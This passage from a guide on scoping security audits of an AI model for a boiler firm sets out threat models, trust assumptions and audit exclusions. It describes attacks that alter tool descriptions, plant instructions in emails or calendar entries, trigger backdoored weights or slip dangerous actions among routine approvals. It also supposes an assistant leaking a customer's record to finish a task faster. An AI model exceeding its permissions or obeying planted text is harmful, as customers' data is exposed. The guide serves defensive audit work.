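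Kearns notes that a defence would require locking or verifying the tools' definitions. A test could use a copy of the template server that changes a tool's description partway through. Locking the description would stop that attack, but not one in which the server leaves the description unchanged and secretly copies the data.

Kearns links the attacks to six of the ten entries in the OWASP agentic list, which leaves another gap. The four missing entries include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, even though the redesign replaced one agent with four. Five attacks worked only against the redesign. Kearns suggests that normal variation between runs or false information passing between agents could explain this, but the tests can't distinguish the two.

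Kearns names the fourth attacker, so readers can see what the tests left out. An audit report should likewise list the attackers it considered but did not test, separately from those it tested.

### A scope for the boiler firm

Suppose the boiler firm has removed its marketplace skills and wants an audit of the assistant as it now runs. This scope assumes that the model service works as supplied:

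- Assets: customers' contact details, appointment times and key-safe codes; the calendar; the parts account; and the firm's outgoing mail.
- Attackers: anyone who can email the firm, fill in a calendar entry or publish a page that the parts agent reads; the calendar company; and staff who use the assistant to reach records they can't open themselves.
- Trusted components: the model service, identified by version; OpenClaw, with its version and settings read from the running system; the office computer, after a check of its accounts and updates; and the logs, which go straight to storage that the assistant can't change.
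- Findings: a customer's details reach an unauthorised person; the assistant sends an email, makes a booking or orders a part without authority; or an outsider's text becomes a saved note that could redirect information, goods or money.
- Exclusions: the eight risks discussed below, each with a named person or organisation responsible for it.
- Review: the firm will revise the scope before it changes the model, adds a tool or skill, or updates OpenClaw.

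The assets stay the same under the other three views, but the auditor has to ask different questions and collect different evidence.

| | Model service trusted | Model untrusted | Broken boundary required | Host untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did untrusted text lead to harm? | Can any request from the model break a rule? | Did the attack get past a configured protection? | Can whoever controls the machine read or alter the work? |
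| Assumption about the model | Its weights are intact, but it may follow planted text | None | An attacker can manipulate it | It is the expected copy, but it may follow planted text |
| Components that must work | Model service, operating system, sandbox and logs | Operating system, isolation, monitor, policy and any labels | Gateway, its host, trusted operators and plugins | Processor protections and the protected runtime |
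| Is the leak of Mrs Adeyemi's address a finding? | Yes, if it traces back to an untrusted source | Yes, if a rule prohibited it; otherwise the policy needs review | Only if the attack bypassed a protection | Yes, if the host's operator obtained it or a rule prohibited it |
| Main evidence | Records of what entered the model and what followed | Hostile requests sent directly to the monitor | The configuration and a demonstrated bypass | A signed report that matches the expected measurements |
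| Most important exclusion to assign | Hidden triggers in the weights | A wrong policy | Harm within the agent's permissions | Side channels and physical attacks |

If the model is untrusted, the auditor can test the monitor without finding an email that makes the model misbehave. A script can request Mrs Adeyemi's record and try to send it to a stranger. This takes less work than testing many different wordings, and the result doesn't depend on which model the firm uses. The auditor still needs to test the whole assistant to check whether every request reaches the monitor.

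If the host is untrusted, the firm also needs someone who can interpret the attestation evidence. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that attestation is useful only to the extent that the recipient understands what it shows about the platform and the code.

### The usual exclusions

An auditor can't examine everything, but each exclusion leaves a way for the harm to occur. For the boiler firm, that harm could again be disclosing Mrs Adeyemi's details.

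| Exclusion | Why auditors exclude it | How it could still expose her details | What else covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or backdoored weights | The firm can't inspect them | A phrase in an ordinary email triggers a leak | The provider's tests for hidden behaviour; a version certificate can reveal only a substitution |
| Provider infrastructure | Another company controls it | An intruder reads her record in the model's input | An independent security audit of the provider |
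| Honest model error | There is no hostile source to trace | The assistant confuses two customers | Accuracy tests on ordinary work |
| Harmful action without an attacker | The audit looks for attacks | The assistant shares her record to finish a task faster | Tests of the model's behaviour and of containment |
| Denial of service | It usually stops work without exposing data | Staff turn off a slow check to clear a backlog | Load tests and spending limits |
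| Side channels | Testing them takes specialist skills and equipment | Someone infers data from activity on shared hardware | A hardware security assessment |
| Deception of staff | The target is a person, not the software | A caller persuades the office manager to change her address | Staff training and a rule to call customers back |
| A wrong policy | The audit checks only whether the software follows it | A rule lets the assistant send any record to anyone | A policy review by whoever is responsible for customer data |

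The last column should name a specific person or organisation. If the boiler firm has nobody to assess side channels, the scope should record that nobody covers them. The owner can then decide whether to accept the risk.

Two audits can also exclude the same risk, each leaving it to the other. *Exposed by Design* (2026) assesses MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. It excludes planted documents that make an agent misuse a legitimate tool, because those attacks target the agent, not the server. Suppose the calendar company's server passes such an assessment, and the boiler firm's auditor therefore leaves calendar entries out of scope. Neither assessment would cover a hostile instruction in a calendar entry, which the server could deliver while working correctly. To avoid this, the firm's auditor should read the other assessment's exclusions as well as its result.

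Honest errors can be common enough to matter more than some attacks. In Kearns's redesign, 54 of 400 ordinary reports failed the accuracy test without any attack. Some of those runs produced no report, but others could have misled a doctor. An auditor who looked only for planted text would have had no reason to examine these failures. The boiler firm could run a sample of ordinary emails through the assistant and check whether it used the right customer's record each time.

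"Denial of service" can refer to several different problems. *AEGIS* (2026) excludes network attacks and floods of requests, but includes single requests with excessive values. For example, someone might ask the boiler firm's calendar tool for every free appointment in the next hundred years. Dehghantanha describes "denial of cash", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. The boiler firm should include that risk even if it excludes network attacks, because it can set a spending limit itself.

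The exclusion for deception of staff also needs to be narrower. An audit of the assistant may exclude a deceptive telephone call to the office manager, but it shouldn't exclude the assistant's own approval requests. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes approval requests that give people too little information or mislead them about what they are allowing. It also warns that an attacker can hide a dangerous action among frequent routine requests. The auditor can test whether each request clearly shows the recipient and the data, and count how many requests staff receive in a day.

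Policy errors are the hardest exclusion to justify when the security claim depends on the policy. The boiler firm's auditor may not be able to decide whether a landlord should know when an engineer will visit his tenant, but the firm can. Before seeing what the policy allows, the office manager could write down the right decision for 20 realistic requests, including ones from landlords, relatives and former customers. The auditor would then run the same requests through the monitor. Any difference would reveal either a mistake in the policy or a decision the firm hadn't made.
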